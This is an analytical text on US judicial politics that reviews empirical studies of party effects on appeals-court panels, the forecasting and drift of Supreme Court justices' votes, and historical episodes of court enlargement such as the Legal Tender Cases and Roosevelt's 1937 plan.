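A panel effect is a change in one member's vote caused by who else sits on the case. A lone judge from the other political party does seem to affect results. In Cohen's data, the weaker litigant won about 13 percent of the time before panels with three Republican appointees, 14 percent with two, 16 percent with one and 20 percent with none. If each judge voted independently and all appointees of a party thought alike, a lone judge would never change the result, because the other two would outvote her.

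These figures alone do not prove that judges influence one another, because appointees of the same party differ among themselves. When a liberal Democrat replaces one of three Republicans, the more moderate of the remaining two Republicans casts the deciding vote. Results would shift a little even if no judge's vote depended on colleagues.

Individual judges' votes give more direct evidence. Kastellec examined nearly 35,000 votes in about 11,500 published decisions from 1961 to 2002. From the mid-1980s, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side more often when they sat with two other Democratic appointees than when they sat with at least one Republican appointee. Kastellec also cites several studies of sex discrimination and employment discrimination cases, which found that male judges were more likely to side with the person alleging discrimination when a woman sat on the panel.

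Scholars have proposed several causes:

- A judge who disagrees may stay silent, either to keep up a custom of unanimity or to avoid the work of writing a dissent.
- A lone judge may threaten to expose the majority. If two judges want to depart from Supreme Court precedent, the third can write a dissent that draws the higher court's attention to it, and the majority may follow the precedent to avoid being overruled.
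- The lone judge may persuade her colleagues during their discussions.
- Three like-minded judges may push one another towards a more extreme position than any of them would have taken alone.

The effect of an appointment depends on which of these causes is operating. If outnumbered judges vote with the majority only to avoid dissenting, a new appointee changes no results until she has an ally on the panel, and her recorded votes will not reflect her views. If she can persuade or threaten her colleagues, she changes some results even when outnumbered. Reluctance to dissent can explain why so many rulings are unanimous, but not, by itself, why a lone judge's presence affects results.

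Kastellec summarises a 1998 study of the appeals court in Washington in which Cross and Tiller found evidence for the threat of exposure. Under Supreme Court doctrine at the time, judges were supposed to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Having a judge whose views differed from the majority's affected how likely a panel was to uphold an agency decision it would normally have wanted to strike down.

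A lone Republican appointee appears to have more influence on a panel than a lone Democratic appointee. In Cohen's figures, adding one Republican appointee to an otherwise Democratic panel cut the weaker party's chance of success by more than three percentage points, while adding one Democratic appointee to an otherwise Republican panel raised it by only about one. Kastellec found the same asymmetry in published rulings. By 2000–2002, panels of three Democratic appointees reached liberal results about 17 percentage points more often than panels with two, but he found no matching effect of a lone Democratic appointee on Republican majorities.

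The threat of exposure might explain this. Republican appointees have usually held a majority on the Supreme Court in recent decades, so a Republican dissenter could more credibly expect its support. But in civil cases between equal parties, Cohen found a clear asymmetry in unpublished rulings and no significant one in published rulings. If fear of the Supreme Court were the cause, the asymmetry should be clearer in published rulings, because they set precedent and attract more attention. Cohen leaves the question open.

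Abortion and capital punishment are exceptions. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman found that party predicted judges' votes on both subjects, but the other judges on the panel made no difference. They concluded that judges vote according to their convictions in these cases. A judge with firm views on abortion is presumably hard to persuade and willing to write a dissent. An appointer therefore needs a majority of the panel on such subjects, because one sympathetic judge among three will only dissent.

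### The gap between the parties has changed

Party seemed to matter little in the appeals courts in the early 1980s. In Kastellec's data, panels of three Republican appointees and panels of three Democratic appointees both reached the liberal result in roughly 45 percent of cases from 1981 to 1985. The rates diverged later in the decade, and from 2000 to 2002 they were 29 percent for the Republican panels and 52 percent for the Democratic ones.

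Kastellec notes that in this period presidents were paying more attention to judicial ideology and the parties in Congress were moving apart. Either would make new judges differ more by party. But judges already on the bench seem to have changed too. In *Judges Judging Judges*, a 2024 working paper revised in March 2026, Cohen and Dehejia examined about 400,000 appeals in which they could identify both the trial judge and the panel, to see whether panels treat trial judges differently depending on which party's president appointed the trial judge.

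Before 2000, how often panels reversed a trial judge did not differ significantly by whether the judge was from their own party or the other party. After 2000, panels reversed trial judges from the other party more often. In published cases since then, a panel of three Republican appointees reversed a Republican-appointed trial judge about 39 percent of the time. Replacing all three with Democratic appointees raised that rate by 8.9 percentage points, or by 6.0 points if the trial judge was also a Democratic appointee.

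With the panel held fixed, the trial judge's party made less difference. Panels of three Democratic appointees reversed Republican-appointed trial judges about 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic-appointed ones. For panels of three Republican appointees, the gap was about 1.3 points in the other direction. These estimates come from a model that treats the decisions to reverse and to publish as linked, since panels make both at once. In the 2024 version, Cohen and Dehejia reported gaps of 6.9 and 3.6 points in published cases. The smaller figures are safer to rely on because panels may choose to publish for political reasons, in which case comparing only published cases would mix the decision to publish with the decision to reverse.

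Appeals judges favored trial judges of their own party most strongly on ideologically contested subjects. Cohen and Dehejia take this to mean that shared legal philosophy matters more than party loyalty. The preference also appeared among appeals judges appointed before 2000, so new appointments cannot fully account for it. This complicates forecasts that assume a judge's views are fixed at appointment. The effect of replacing one party's appointee with the other's has also grown over time, as it did in the civil rights suits that Hubert and Copus studied.

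### How random the draw is

All of these findings depend on judges being assigned at random. In 2015 the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Marin Levy published an article challenging the assumption that the appeals courts assign panels this way. Each circuit has its own procedure, and the people who draw up the calendar have to work around holidays, avoid giving a judge several sittings in a row, and respect the preferences of senior judges, who are semi-retired and choose when to sit. Judges also withdraw from cases in which they have a conflict of interest.

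These departures from chance, such as putting the same two judges together unusually often or letting a senior judge sit only in spring, bias the comparison only if particular kinds of case go to particular kinds of panel. According to Cohen, research on assignment finds that the departures are small and unrelated to what scholars of party effects measure. When Cohen and Dehejia checked their own data, the type of case and the trial judge's party, sex, race, age and experience did not differ significantly between panels with more and fewer Democratic appointees. Such checks cannot rule out unrecorded differences, like the strength of the legal arguments, but those would produce a consistent party pattern only if a clerk deliberately steered cases.

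A bigger limitation is that judges are assigned by lot only after someone has appealed. Litigants deciding whether to appeal don't know their panel, but they know the make-up of the circuit. If a president fills the circuit with sympathetic judges, litigants may change which cases they appeal, and comparing panels within one circuit and year would miss that change.

### What party labels miss

The appointing president's party is a crude measure of a judge's views. It doesn't distinguish between the appointees of different Republican presidents, or account for how much the Senate limited the president's choice. Until November 2013, 41 senators could block a nominee to the appeals courts, so presidents often had to consider the other party's wishes. Since then, a bare majority has been enough to confirm. Cohen expects this change to strengthen the link between a judge's views and the president's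 party. If so, averages from 1985 to 2020 may understate the effect of more recent appointees.

Crude labels generally make an effect look smaller than it is, because they put some moderate or atypical judges in each group. The same applies to Cohen's labels for litigants, which count a giant corporation suing the federal government as the weaker party. An appointer who knows a candidate's record should be able to do better than the party average. Even when cases are assigned by lot, estimating how much better requires a finer measure of each judge's views.

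The studies also mainly measure who wins. They count a reversal the same way whether the panel sends the case back on a technicality or rewrites the law in the appellant's favour. The figures for published rulings show that more Democratic appointees mean more wins for weaker parties in cases that set precedent. An appointer who wants new legal rules would also need to know how broad those precedents are, which the figures don't measure.

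### From averages to forecasts

Knowing a panel's party make-up often changes how confident a forecaster should be about a single case without changing the best prediction. Across Cohen's six categories, a forecaster who predicts that the stronger party will win should be right about 87 percent of the time before three Republican appointees and about 80 percent of the time before three Democratic ones. In Kastellec's published cases from 2000 to 2002, the best prediction did change, from conservative to liberal, but a forecaster who predicted a liberal result from every all-Democratic panel would have been right only 52 percent of the time.

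The averages also do not show exactly how many cases depend on which panel is drawn. If weaker parties win 13 percent of cases before one kind of panel and 20 percent before the other, at least 7 cases in 100 would come out differently. The number could be as high as 33 if none of the weaker parties who won before one kind of panel would have won before the other. An appointer who cares about one type of dispute could therefore gain more or less than the overall gap suggests.

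The direction of the shift is dependable over many cases. Cohen found the association in all twelve circuits she studied and under every president in the period. The effect is modest, partly because most panels are mixed. According to Kastellec, 70 to 80 percent of panels since the mid-1950s have had at least one judge from each party. Suppose the share of Democratic appointees in a large circuit rises from 40 to 60 percent, which would be a large political victory. With random draws, all-Democratic panels rise from about 6 to 22 percent, and all-Republican panels fall from 22 to 6 percent. Cohen's figures for each type of panel then imply that the weaker party's overall chance of winning rises from about 14.9 to 16.3 percent, or roughly one extra win in every 70 such appeals.

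Even small shifts change many results on courts that decide so many cases. President George W. Bush appointed 62 appeals judges, and about half of the cases in Cohen's data from 2001 to 2020 had at least one of them on the panel. She estimated that about 10,000 results over the 20 years would have been different if Al Gore had won in 2000 and 2004 and filled the same vacancies with Democratic appointees. Those changes include about 2,500 more wins for criminal defendants and 1,500 more for immigrants. If the courts decided about 20,000 cases a year, as she counted for 2020, the total is roughly one in 20 of the cases that Bush's appointees helped decide.

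The rules for forming panels also affect how much an appointer gains. Tiller and Cross proposed requiring at least one judge from each party on every panel. On Cohen's figures, that would narrow the range of the weaker party's chances from 13–20 percent to about 14–16 percent, so replacing one party's judges with the other's would change fewer results. Under the present rules, an appointer who wants to win a particular case needs a favourable draw as well as favourable appointments. Even then, the full court can set the panel's ruling aside, as the Fourth Circuit did in 2007.

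## Whether appointees vote as their appointers expected

Presidents know much more about a Supreme Court nominee than which party the nominee belongs to. They can study the nominee's past rulings, votes in Congress, speeches and private memos. Political scientists have turned some of this evidence into scores and compared them with each justice's later votes to see how reliably appointees voted as expected, and for how long.

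### Scoring nominees before they join

In 1989, Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover published scores for the perceived ideology of US Supreme Court nominees, based on newspaper editorials from the time of each nomination. They counted how many statements in the editorials described the nominee as liberal, moderate or conservative. On the 0-to-1 version of their scale, 0 is extremely conservative and 1 is extremely liberal. Thurgood Marshall scored 1, Antonin Scalia scored 0, and Sandra Day O'Connor looked like a moderate at about 0.4.

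Some nominees attracted few editorials, which makes their scores unreliable. After 1952, editorial writers concentrated on civil rights and civil liberties, so the scores are a weaker measure of a nominee's views on business regulation or trade unions.

Cameron and Park (2009), in *How Will They Vote?*, tried to fill the gap by adding a second measure, based on the nominee's political past. For the five nominees who had served in Congress and the three already on the court, they used the nominees' own votes. For most former appeals judges, they used an estimate based on the politicians who had put them on the appeals court. For everyone else, they used the political position of the nominating president. They then extracted what the editorials and the political measure had in common and placed the result on the scale that political scientists use for senators' votes, where negative numbers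 are liberal.

Adding the second measure can change a justice's score, as it did for O'Connor. Her score from the editorials alone was 0.07, close to that of the liberal Republican senator Olympia Snowe, probably because O'Connor had seemed moderate on abortion as a state legislator. Her combined score was just under 0.4, partly because the conservative Ronald Reagan had nominated her. Based on her first-year votes, her score was 0.29, nearer the combined score.

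Only eight of the 44 nominations from 1937 to 2006 involved someone with a voting record in Congress or on the court. When a president chose two people who had neither such a record nor an appeals court career, the editorials were the only way to distinguish them.

### Scoring justices by their votes

Researchers usually measure justices' later behaviour with Martin-Quinn scores, which Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn developed. These scores estimate each justice's ideological position, or ideal point, in each term, based on which justices vote together. Higher scores indicate more conservative positions, and scores have ranged from about −6 to about 4.

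Counting liberal and conservative votes can mislead because the cases change. *On the perils of drawing inferences about Supreme Court justices* (Epstein, Quinn and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a moderate justice who hears appeals about police searches. In her first term, the lower courts have excluded evidence on very strict grounds, and she sides with the defendant in one case out of ten. In her second term, the lower courts have allowed searches without a warrant, and she sides with the defendant in nine out of ten. Judged by her votes alone, she would seem to have become much more liberal, even though her views have not changed.

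Martin and Quinn's method avoids this by estimating each case's dividing point along with the justices' positions. It compares justices who never served together through shared colleagues. Earl Warren and Scalia, for example, both served with William Brennan.

If every justice appears to shift by the same amount in the same direction, Martin and Quinn's method assumes that the shift comes from the cases. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007) explain in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* that the Martin-Quinn scores therefore can't detect a change in views that all nine justices share.

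A single liberal-to-conservative scale also describes some justices poorly. Stanley Reed, whom Franklin Roosevelt appointed in 1938, reliably supported federal regulation of the economy and deferred to the government on national security. He scored as a liberal while economic cases dominated the court's work and as a conservative once security cases did, which could be mistaken for a change in his views.

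Martin-Quinn scores also leave out unanimous cases, which made up roughly four in ten of the cases the justices heard in full in the term that ended in summer 2025. The scores do not record what a justice wrote or why.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Cameron and Park report the accuracy of their forecasts as R². This is the proportion by which squared errors shrink when they forecast each nominee's voting score from the nominee's pre-appointment score instead of guessing the average voting score for everyone. R² is 1 if every forecast is perfect and 0 if the forecasts are no better than guessing the average.

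For justices who joined after about 1957, Cameron and Park give an R² of 0.77 for average voting over their first five years. This means the typical error is a little under half what it would be if the forecaster guessed the average for every justice, not that the forecaster predicts 77 percent of votes correctly.

The same article's table gives a lower figure, 0.70, for what appears to be the same forecast. The table adjusts for the small number of justices, but that would only reduce 0.77 to about 0.75. The lower figure is safer to rely on. The table below gives the adjusted R² for the combined score.

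| Votes to forecast | Nominees of 1937–1957 | Nominees of 1958–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Average of first five years | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Average of first ten years | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Whole career, if ten years or more | 0.08 | 0.53 |

Before 1958, presidents could have learned little from this kind of information about how a nominee would vote. Afterwards, they could use it to predict a justice's votes very well in the first year and moderately well over a whole career. The figures for the later period cover only 21 justices for the first year and 16 for longer periods, so one or two unusual careers could change them noticeably.

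Much of this accuracy comes from knowing who made the appointment. For the later group, the president's own position had an adjusted R² of 0.68 for the first year and 0.44 for the first five years. The editorials and the nominee's past therefore add the most over the longer period.

Accuracy also varied by subject. For the later group, the combined score had an adjusted R² of 0.71 for the share of liberal votes in economic cases and 0.67 in civil liberties cases, but only 0.31 in federalism cases and 0.27 in cases about judicial power, and it was useless in tax cases. Cameron and Park tested six subjects, but not the president's own powers, which are often what a president most wants to know about.

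These figures describe how well a line fits justices whose votes were already known. Cameron and Park also predicted that two new justices, John Roberts and Samuel Alito, would each take the liberal side in about 6 percent of civil liberties cases. The margin of error for Roberts ran from −4 to 16 percent. A share of votes can't be negative, so the straight-line method did not work well for nominees this conservative.

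### Why forecasts improved

The share of nominees who were judges rose from 47 percent in 1937 to 1957 to 78 percent in 1958 to 2005. Cameron and Park suggest that a judge's past rulings are a better guide to future rulings than a politician's career, especially if the judge has already dealt with subjects like abortion and capital punishment. They did not test this explanation.

Presidents also changed what they looked for in a justice. Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower often had aims besides policy, but according to *Making the Supreme Court*, later presidents built screening procedures and promoted promising lawyers to the lower courts, where they could see how those lawyers ruled. Activists and interest groups pressed them to do so. Conservatives adopted the slogan "No more Souters!" after David Souter, a Republican appointee, repeatedly voted with the liberals.

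Cameron and Kastellec measured what share of justices in each decade voted on the opposite ideological side from their appointing president's party. They counted a Republican appointee as out of place if the justice's average Martin-Quinn score for the decade was on the liberal side of zero, and a Democratic appointee if it was on the conservative side. The share out of place was 59 percent in the 1940s and 64 percent in the 1950s. It fell to between 25 and 33 percent from the 1960s to the 1990s, then to 16 percent in the 2000s and zero in the 2010s.

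Better vetting may not explain all of this, because the parties were also moving apart. In the 1940s a Democratic president could choose a conservative Democrat and get the votes he wanted.

To isolate the effect of vetting, Cameron and Kastellec gave each justice a point for each of four qualifications that make a nominee's views easier to judge: experience as a federal judge, as an executive branch lawyer and as a law professor, and a degree from a top law school. They compared the totals with how closely each justice's votes matched the appointing president's positions. Justices with more points tended to vote more closely in line with those positions, but in simple comparisons the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

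The relationship became statistically significant when Cameron and Kastellec used only the differences in qualifications that correlated with the number of demands about the court in the president's party platform. This approach assumes that platforms affect votes only through those four qualifications. But a president under pressure from his party might also choose the more committed of two candidates with identical careers, and the approach would then overstate the qualifications' effect.

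All these calculations leave out John Paul Stevens. He had all four qualifications, but his votes matched President Ford's positions less closely than any other justice's votes matched the appointing president's. Leaving him out makes the index look more useful than it would have been to Ford. Such a mismatch does not always disappoint the president, though. In 2005 Ford wrote that he was willing to let history judge his presidency on Stevens's nomination alone.

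The evidence is stronger for promises on specific subjects. From 1980, Republican platforms repeatedly called for judges who opposed abortion. *Making the Supreme Court* estimates that Republican appointees chosen under such a pledge voted conservatively in about 85 percent of abortion cases, compared with 43 percent for other Republican appointees. Some of that gap arose because the first group was more conservative in general, voting conservatively in 70 percent of other cases compared with 54 percent for the second group. Subtracting this 16-point gap from the 42-point gap on abortion leaves 26 percentage points that the pledge may explain. A similar calculation for pledges on law and order leaves 8 points.

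Despite an average difference of 26 points, anti-abortion activists waited decades for the ruling they most wanted. In Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992), O'Connor, Souter and Anthony Kennedy together wrote the opinion that preserved the core of the constitutional right to abortion. Presidents had chosen all three under an anti-abortion pledge. The court did not abolish the right until 2022, when all three justices President Trump had appointed in his first term voted to do so.

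### How far justices drift

The falling accuracy of long-term forecasts suggests that justices' positions shift after they join the court. Segal, Timpone and Howard reached this conclusion in *Buyer Beware?* (2000). As Epstein and colleagues summarise it, presidents often succeeded in appointing like-minded justices in the short run, but over time the justices on average moved away from the presidents who had appointed them.

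Drift is a lasting change in a member's voting after appointment. Epstein and colleagues looked for it among the 26 justices who joined the court from 1937 onwards and had served at least ten terms by 2005. Twelve moved left, seven moved right and three moved in both directions. The other four stayed roughly where they had started.

Of the 19 justices who moved in a single direction, 15 moved away from the appointing president's party. Nine of the twelve who moved left were Republican appointees, and six of the seven who moved right were Democratic appointees. This may be because presidents choose people from their own side, who have more room to move towards the other side than away from it. All six Democratic appointees who moved right had joined the court by 1962, so the more recent movement was mostly to the left.

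Forecasts of justices' voting became less precise as the justices drifted, but they were still useful. Epstein and colleagues used newspaper editorials to predict each justice's Martin-Quinn score in the first and tenth terms. The typical error rose from about 1.0 point in the first term to 1.4 in the tenth, but nominees who had looked more conservative in the editorials still tended to vote more conservatively. The justices in the study served for 21 years on average, so presidents who wanted a lasting legacy also had to consider how their appointees would vote in their second decade.

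A statistically clear shift in a justice's views can still change very few votes. Scalia became more conservative, but he was already so conservative when he joined the court that he would probably have voted the same way in most cases without the shift. O'Connor moved less, but she started near the middle of the court, where a shift mattered more. Epstein and colleagues estimate that if she had kept her early views, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote in 2003 to uphold a law school's affirmative action programme.

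The study ends too early to cover ten terms of Roberts or Alito, or any of President Trump's appointees. The justices divided by party in the 2010s, which suggests that recent appointees have not drifted across the ideological middle, though they may have drifted within their own side.

### One justice who moved and one who did not

President Nixon appointed Harry Blackmun in 1970, expecting him to be a moderate conservative who would be tough on crime. The editorials implied a Martin-Quinn score of 1.69 for Blackmun's first term, and his votes gave him 1.86. He was so close to Chief Justice Warren Burger, a boyhood friend, that commentators called them the "Minnesota Twins".

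Blackmun's average for the rest of his career was −0.19. In 1972 he dissented when the court struck down existing death penalty laws, and in 1976 he voted to uphold new ones. By 1994 he had decided to stop voting for any death sentence. He once told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before, and he believed the court had moved. His death penalty votes make that hard to accept, because he changed his position on the same issue.

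Blackmun at first voted as Nixon, who appointed him, had wanted. But Epstein and colleagues estimate that Blackmun would probably have voted against the new death penalty laws if the court had considered them after 1985, when Nixon had been out of office for more than ten years.

Frank Murphy, whom Roosevelt appointed in 1940, is the clearest example of a justice whose voting stayed consistent. The editorials rated him extremely liberal, and he voted that way until he died in 1949. Epstein and colleagues compared each justice's first term with every later one, and Murphy was the only one of the 26 with no significant difference in any term. But his career was one of the shortest in the study, so he had less time to change.

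### Why first-year votes mislead

Even a justice's first year of votes is a limited guide to later ones. In the 2008 study, 22 of the 26 justices differed significantly from their first term in more than half of their later terms. Eleven had become more liberal and nine more conservative, while two had been more liberal than in their first term at some times and more conservative at others. The study could not predict which way a new justice would move.

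Souter had moved clearly to the left by his second term. After his first term, the chair of the Democratic National Committee had accused him of "demonstrating his loyalty to Republican extremism". Linda Greenhouse, who covered the court for the New York Times, noticed then that Souter's first-term record looked conservative partly because the court had heard unusually many criminal cases, in which he voted most consistently with Chief Justice Rehnquist.

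In 1992, Justice Souter voted with a five-to-four majority to ban clergy-led prayers at public school graduations. Epstein and colleagues estimate that he would probably have voted to allow them a year earlier, which might have reversed the result. An appointer who brought the case in 1992 because of Souter's first-year record would have lost.

### Shared ideology and personal loyalty

A justice may side with the appointing president out of shared ideology or personal loyalty. Ideological scores can't easily separate the two motives, since either one produces votes the president likes. But loyalty should help only the appointing president, while shared ideology should help any president with similar views and may lead the justice to vote against the appointer when those views favor the other side.

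In *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President* (2016), Lee Epstein and Eric Posner examined votes from 1937 to 2014 and found that justices sided with the government more often while the president who had appointed them was in office than under later presidents. The difference remained even when the later president came from the same party, and it was much larger among Democratic appointees than Republican ones. US justices have secure life tenure, so fear of removal is an unlikely cause, though it may explain why Argentine justices turned against weakening governments.

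Drift in justices' views could produce some of the same pattern. A justice who agrees closely with the appointing president at first and then moves away will side with the government less often under the next president, whether or not loyalty plays a part. Presidents also choose justices with current disputes in mind, and those disputes may have changed by the time a successor takes office. Epstein and Posner's result is therefore better evidence that appointers have an early advantage than that justices feel personally indebted to them.

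President Trump's second term offers a more direct comparison, because three justices he appointed in his first term, Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have ruled on his powers. In Trump v. CASA, in June 2025, all three were in the six-to-three majority that limited trial judges' power to block a president's policies nationwide, and Barrett wrote the opinion. The court also granted most of the administration's emergency requests that year, usually with the support of all three.

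President Trump's three Supreme Court appointees have not always voted together. In December 2025, in Trump v. Illinois, the court refused to let him deploy the National Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit continued. Kavanaugh agreed with the result and Barrett recorded no dissent, but Gorsuch dissented.

In February 2026, in a case central to President Trump's economic programme, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in Learning Resources v. Trump that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Two of his three appointees, Gorsuch and Barrett, voted against him, while the third, Kavanaugh, wrote the main dissent. A forecaster who expected all three to side with him would have been wrong about two of them.

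Gorsuch and Barrett also joined a part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine to rule against the president who appointed them. Under this doctrine, a president who claims a power of great economic or political importance needs clear permission from Congress. In 2023, all three Trump appointees had joined a ruling that used it to stop President Biden from cancelling student debt.

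Kavanaugh voted against Biden and for Trump in the two cases, as one would expect if he were loyal to Trump. But he argued that the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs and that tariffs were a traditional way of regulating imports. To tell whether loyalty played any part, a forecaster would need to see how he votes when a Democratic president claims a similar power over foreign trade.

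## Court enlargements in the United States

Congress and the state legislatures can change a court's membership by adding seats instead of waiting for justices to leave. They have rarely done so with the open aim of reversing a court's rulings, so the evidence is limited to a few episodes, each with complications. The US Supreme Court reversed itself in the 1870s after gaining two members, and it changed course in 1937 while a president was threatening to add members but had not added any.

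### The Legal Tender Cases

To pay for the Civil War, Congress in 1862 issued paper money that holders could not exchange for gold, and required creditors to accept it. These greenbacks soon traded well below gold, so lenders who had expected gold lost money. On 7 February 1870, the Supreme Court ruled four to three in Hepburn v. Griswold that Congress could not make creditors accept greenbacks for debts made before the law. The ruling dismayed President Ulysses Grant's Republican administration, as well as railroads and others who owed money under old contracts.

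Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote the opinion, had issued the greenbacks himself as Abraham Lincoln's Treasury secretary. Congressman George Boutwell later recalled Lincoln saying that he wanted a chief justice who would uphold them. Lincoln had about as much evidence of how Chase would rule as an appointer can hope for, but Chase ruled against the greenbacks.

Congress had changed the court's size twice in the previous four years. In 1866 it reduced the court from ten seats to seven, to take effect as justices left, and in April 1869 it set the number at nine. *Packing State Supreme Courts* (Zschirnt, 2024) describes the motives as largely political, with Republicans first wanting to deny President Andrew Johnson any appointments and then to guarantee Grant one. The court had eight members in 1869, so the new law created one vacancy. A second opened when Robert Grier, who was old and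 ill, resigned at the end of January 1870. Grant nominated William Strong and Joseph Bradley on the day the court announced Hepburn.

The enlarged court agreed to hear the question again. On 1 May 1871, in Knox v. Lee, it upheld the law by five to four, for debts made both before and after it passed.

| Case | Against the law | For the law |
|---|---|---|
| Hepburn v. Griswold, 1870 | Chase, Nelson, Clifford, Field | Miller, Swayne, Davis |
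| Knox v. Lee, 1871 | Chase, Nelson, Clifford, Field | Miller, Swayne, Davis, Strong, Bradley |

None of the seven justices who voted in both cases changed sides. The law was the same and only 15 months had passed, so it is hard to explain the reversal except by the two new votes. The result lasted, and in 1884 the court upheld greenbacks in peacetime by eight to one.

This result required both the added seat and Grier's resignation. Before resigning, Grier had sided with Chase. If he had stayed and kept to that view, the law's opponents would still have had a five-to-four majority after one new justice joined. But if Congress had left the 1866 law in place, Grier's seat would have disappeared when he resigned, and the four-to-three ruling would have stood.

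Historians have long argued over whether Grant packed the court. Congress added the ninth seat ten months before Hepburn, so it was not responding to that ruling. Grant had also chosen Ebenezer Hoar and Edwin Stanton for the two vacancies before the ruling. He turned to Strong and Bradley because the Senate rejected Hoar, and Stanton died days after the Senate confirmed him.

On the other hand, Strong had already upheld the greenbacks as a judge in Pennsylvania. In 1876 Hamilton Fish, Grant's secretary of state, recorded Grant's account of the appointments in his diary. Grant said he had asked neither Strong nor Bradley for a pledge, but he had wanted the law upheld, knew of Strong's ruling and had reason to think that Bradley agreed with it.

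The evidence suggests that Grant had the greenbacks in mind when he filled the vacancies, but did not create the vacancies to protect the currency. He might have got the same votes anyway, because most leading Republicans supported the law that made greenbacks legal tender, and Chase was a conspicuous exception. Grant's nominees' votes were easier to predict than most, because he cared about one question that the court was sure to face again soon, and one of the nominees had already ruled on it.

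### Roosevelt's plan of 1937

Franklin Roosevelt objected to several Supreme Court rulings. In May 1935 the Court unanimously struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central part of his early economic programme. In 1936 it struck down his farm programme by six to three in January and, in Morehead v. New York ex rel. Tipaldo, New York's minimum wage for women by five to four in June.

On 5 February 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint one new justice for each sitting justice over 70 who did not retire, up to six. Six justices were over 70, so the court could have grown to 15 members. Six loyal new justices could have reversed the farm and minimum wage rulings, but reversing the unanimous ruling would also have required some of the nine existing justices to change their minds.

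Congress never created the seats, but the rulings changed anyway. On 29 March 1937, in West Coast Hotel v. Parrish, the court upheld Washington state's minimum wage for women by five to four. The membership was the same as in the New York case, and only Justice Owen Roberts had changed sides. People soon joked about "the switch in time that saved nine", but the order of events makes it doubtful that Roberts switched to prevent the enlargement.

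| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 1936 | Roberts joins the majority against New York's minimum wage |
| 3 November 1936 | Roosevelt wins re-election, carrying 46 of 48 states |
| 19 December 1936 | In a private conference, Roberts votes to uphold Washington's minimum wage |
| 5 February 1937 | Roosevelt announces his plan |
| 29 March 1937 | The court announces its ruling in West Coast Hotel |
| 12 April 1937 | The court upholds the National Labor Relations Act, five to four |
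| 22 July 1937 | The Senate sends the plan back to committee, in effect killing it |

The justices split four to four in December because Harlan Stone was ill, and they held the case until he could vote. Stone had voted to uphold New York's law in June, so his vote was hardly in doubt. Roberts had therefore cast the decisive vote about seven weeks before Roosevelt announced the plan.

Roberts later explained that he had voted against New York's law because the state had not asked the court to overrule its 1923 precedent against minimum wages. Sceptics reply that he joined an opinion reaffirming that precedent and wrote no separate opinion.

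Other pressure might have moved Roberts even if the plan did not. His December vote came less than seven weeks after Roosevelt's landslide, and members of Congress had already proposed several ways to curb the court. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Court Packing* reports that Joshua Braver, the law professor who wrote the 2020 history of packing, thinks the court was responding to these milder threats and was ready to uphold minimum wages before Roosevelt announced the plan.

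The plan itself is more likely to have influenced the April ruling on the National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers' right to form unions, because the justices heard argument in that case the week after the announcement. Roberts and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes voted to uphold the act, although a year earlier both had rejected federal regulation of labour relations in coal mining. But the government's lawyers had also found a stronger case, against a steel company that plainly did business across the country.

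Ho and Quinn used votes from the 1931 to 1940 terms to estimate Roberts's sudden and temporary shift, but their estimates cannot settle the matter either. They measured his position term by term, and the 1936 term, which ran from October 1936 to the following summer, included the election, the December conference and the plan. A shift in that term is consistent with pressure from any of them. Roberts's later move back fits the idea that he was responding to a passing danger, though a different mix of cases could also have contributed.

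Ho and Quinn thought the length of Justice Owen Roberts's shift mattered little to the court's later course, because Roosevelt's appointees were overwhelmingly responsible for its long-term transformation. In March 1937 Congress guaranteed full pay to justices who retired, and in May Willis Van Devanter, one of the four most conservative justices, announced his retirement. Roosevelt replaced him with Hugo Black. By early 1940 Roosevelt had appointed five of the nine justices, and by the summer of 1941 seven. In February 1941 the court unanimously upheld a national minimum wage.

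Roosevelt got reliable votes for economic regulation by filling ordinary vacancies, three or four years after he had tried to get them by adding seats to the Court. His appointees were much less predictable on other subjects. They largely account for the high share of 1940s justices who voted against the party of the president who appointed them.

The threat was also politically damaging and hard to carry out. The plan failed in 1937 even though Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in both houses of Congress. A president in Roosevelt's position would have had to estimate how likely Congress was to create the seats before considering how the new justices would vote.

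### New federal judgeships

Congress has added many seats to the lower federal courts with far less controversy, usually arguing that judges have too many cases. De Figueiredo and Tiller argue in *Congressional Control of the Courts* that caseloads help determine how many judgeships Congress creates, but that politics often determines when. Members of Congress benefit more from new seats if a president from their own party will fill them, so they can be expected to wait until one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency.

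In 1801 the defeated Federalists created 18 judgeships in the last month of their term, and their opponents repealed the law the next year. On 3 March 1891 Republicans nearly doubled the number of federal appeals judges, one day before Democrats took over the House.

For later years, de Figueiredo and Tiller compared new judgeships with requests from the Judicial Conference, which represents the federal courts on administrative matters. Between 1965 and 1991 the conference asked for more appeals judges 14 times, and Congress acted on five.

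| Year of request | Judgeships requested | Judgeships created | Who held power when Congress acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3 | 6 | Democrats |
| 1967 | 8 | 9 | Democrats |
| 1977 | 25 | 35 | Democrats |
| 1983 | 24 | 24 | Republican president and Senate, Democratic House |
| 1990 | 20 | 11 | Republican president, Democratic Congress |

Congress created 50 judgeships after requests for 36 when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, but only 35 after requests for 44 under divided government. Nearly all the requests it ignored also came under divided government. However, two of the five expansions came without unified control, and Congress ignored a request in 1980 when Democrats held both branches, though it had created 35 judgeships only two years before. Using data going back to 1869, de Figueiredo and Tiller found strong support for their argument about timing.

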